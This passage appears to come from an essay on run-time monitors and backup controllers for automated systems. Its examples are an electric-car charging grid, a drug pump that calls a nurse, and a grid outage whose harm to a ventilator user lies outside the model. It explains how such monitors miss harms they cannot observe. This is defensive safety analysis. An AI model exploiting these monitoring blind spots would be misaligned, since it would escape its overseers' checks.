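Many systems cannot simply switch off. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe. The backup has to bring the car to a safe state, and what counts as safe depends on the application.

On a power grid, stopping can cause the harm that the specification was meant to prevent. Suppose 10,000 electric cars start charging at 7 kW each on a network with a 30 MW limit. Disconnecting the network would protect the equipment but leave people without heating. Reducing every charger to 2.9 kW would keep the load at 29 MW without cutting off any homes. But if 20% of owners override the reduction, the load is 37 MW, and the other chargers have to drop below 2 kW. The 2024 paper allows for several levels of backup, so the operator could reduce charging first and disconnect homes only if that fails.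 The monitor then has to act early enough to leave time for both.

In a hospital, the backup is often a member of staff. Suppose a pump delivers a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, and the readings no longer fit the model. Stopping the drug could kill the patient within minutes. The last approved rate is safe for 20 minutes, so the pump keeps to it and calls a nurse.

This backup relies on the nurse's behaviour. If nurses arrive in time for 98% of calls and the ward has ten alarms a day, one patient waits too long every five days on average. False alarms may also make nurses respond more slowly. The Tempe crash happened with a safety driver in the car, so having a human backup does not show that the person will act in time. The nurse's response time needs a limit, a monitor and a further fallback, just as a pedestrian's speed does.

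### Harm that no sensor records

A monitor can detect prediction errors only in quantities that the model includes. Suppose the grid controller cuts off Station Road for 90 minutes. The model predicts an outage of that length and the monitor measures one, so it raises no alarm, even though the outage has shut off the ventilator of a man at number 14, which the model does not include.

Ammann describes run-time monitoring as a check on whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. This check cannot flag observations of anything the model leaves out. Learned models may make this problem worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a model can keep everything it needs for its task and still lose a fact that matters for safety.

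An operator can add information from outside the model, such as the number of emergency calls from each district during a power cut. A sharp rise could reveal a harm that nobody had listed. But one extra call from a town of 12,000 homes would hardly stand out, and by the time it came, the man's battery would already be empty.
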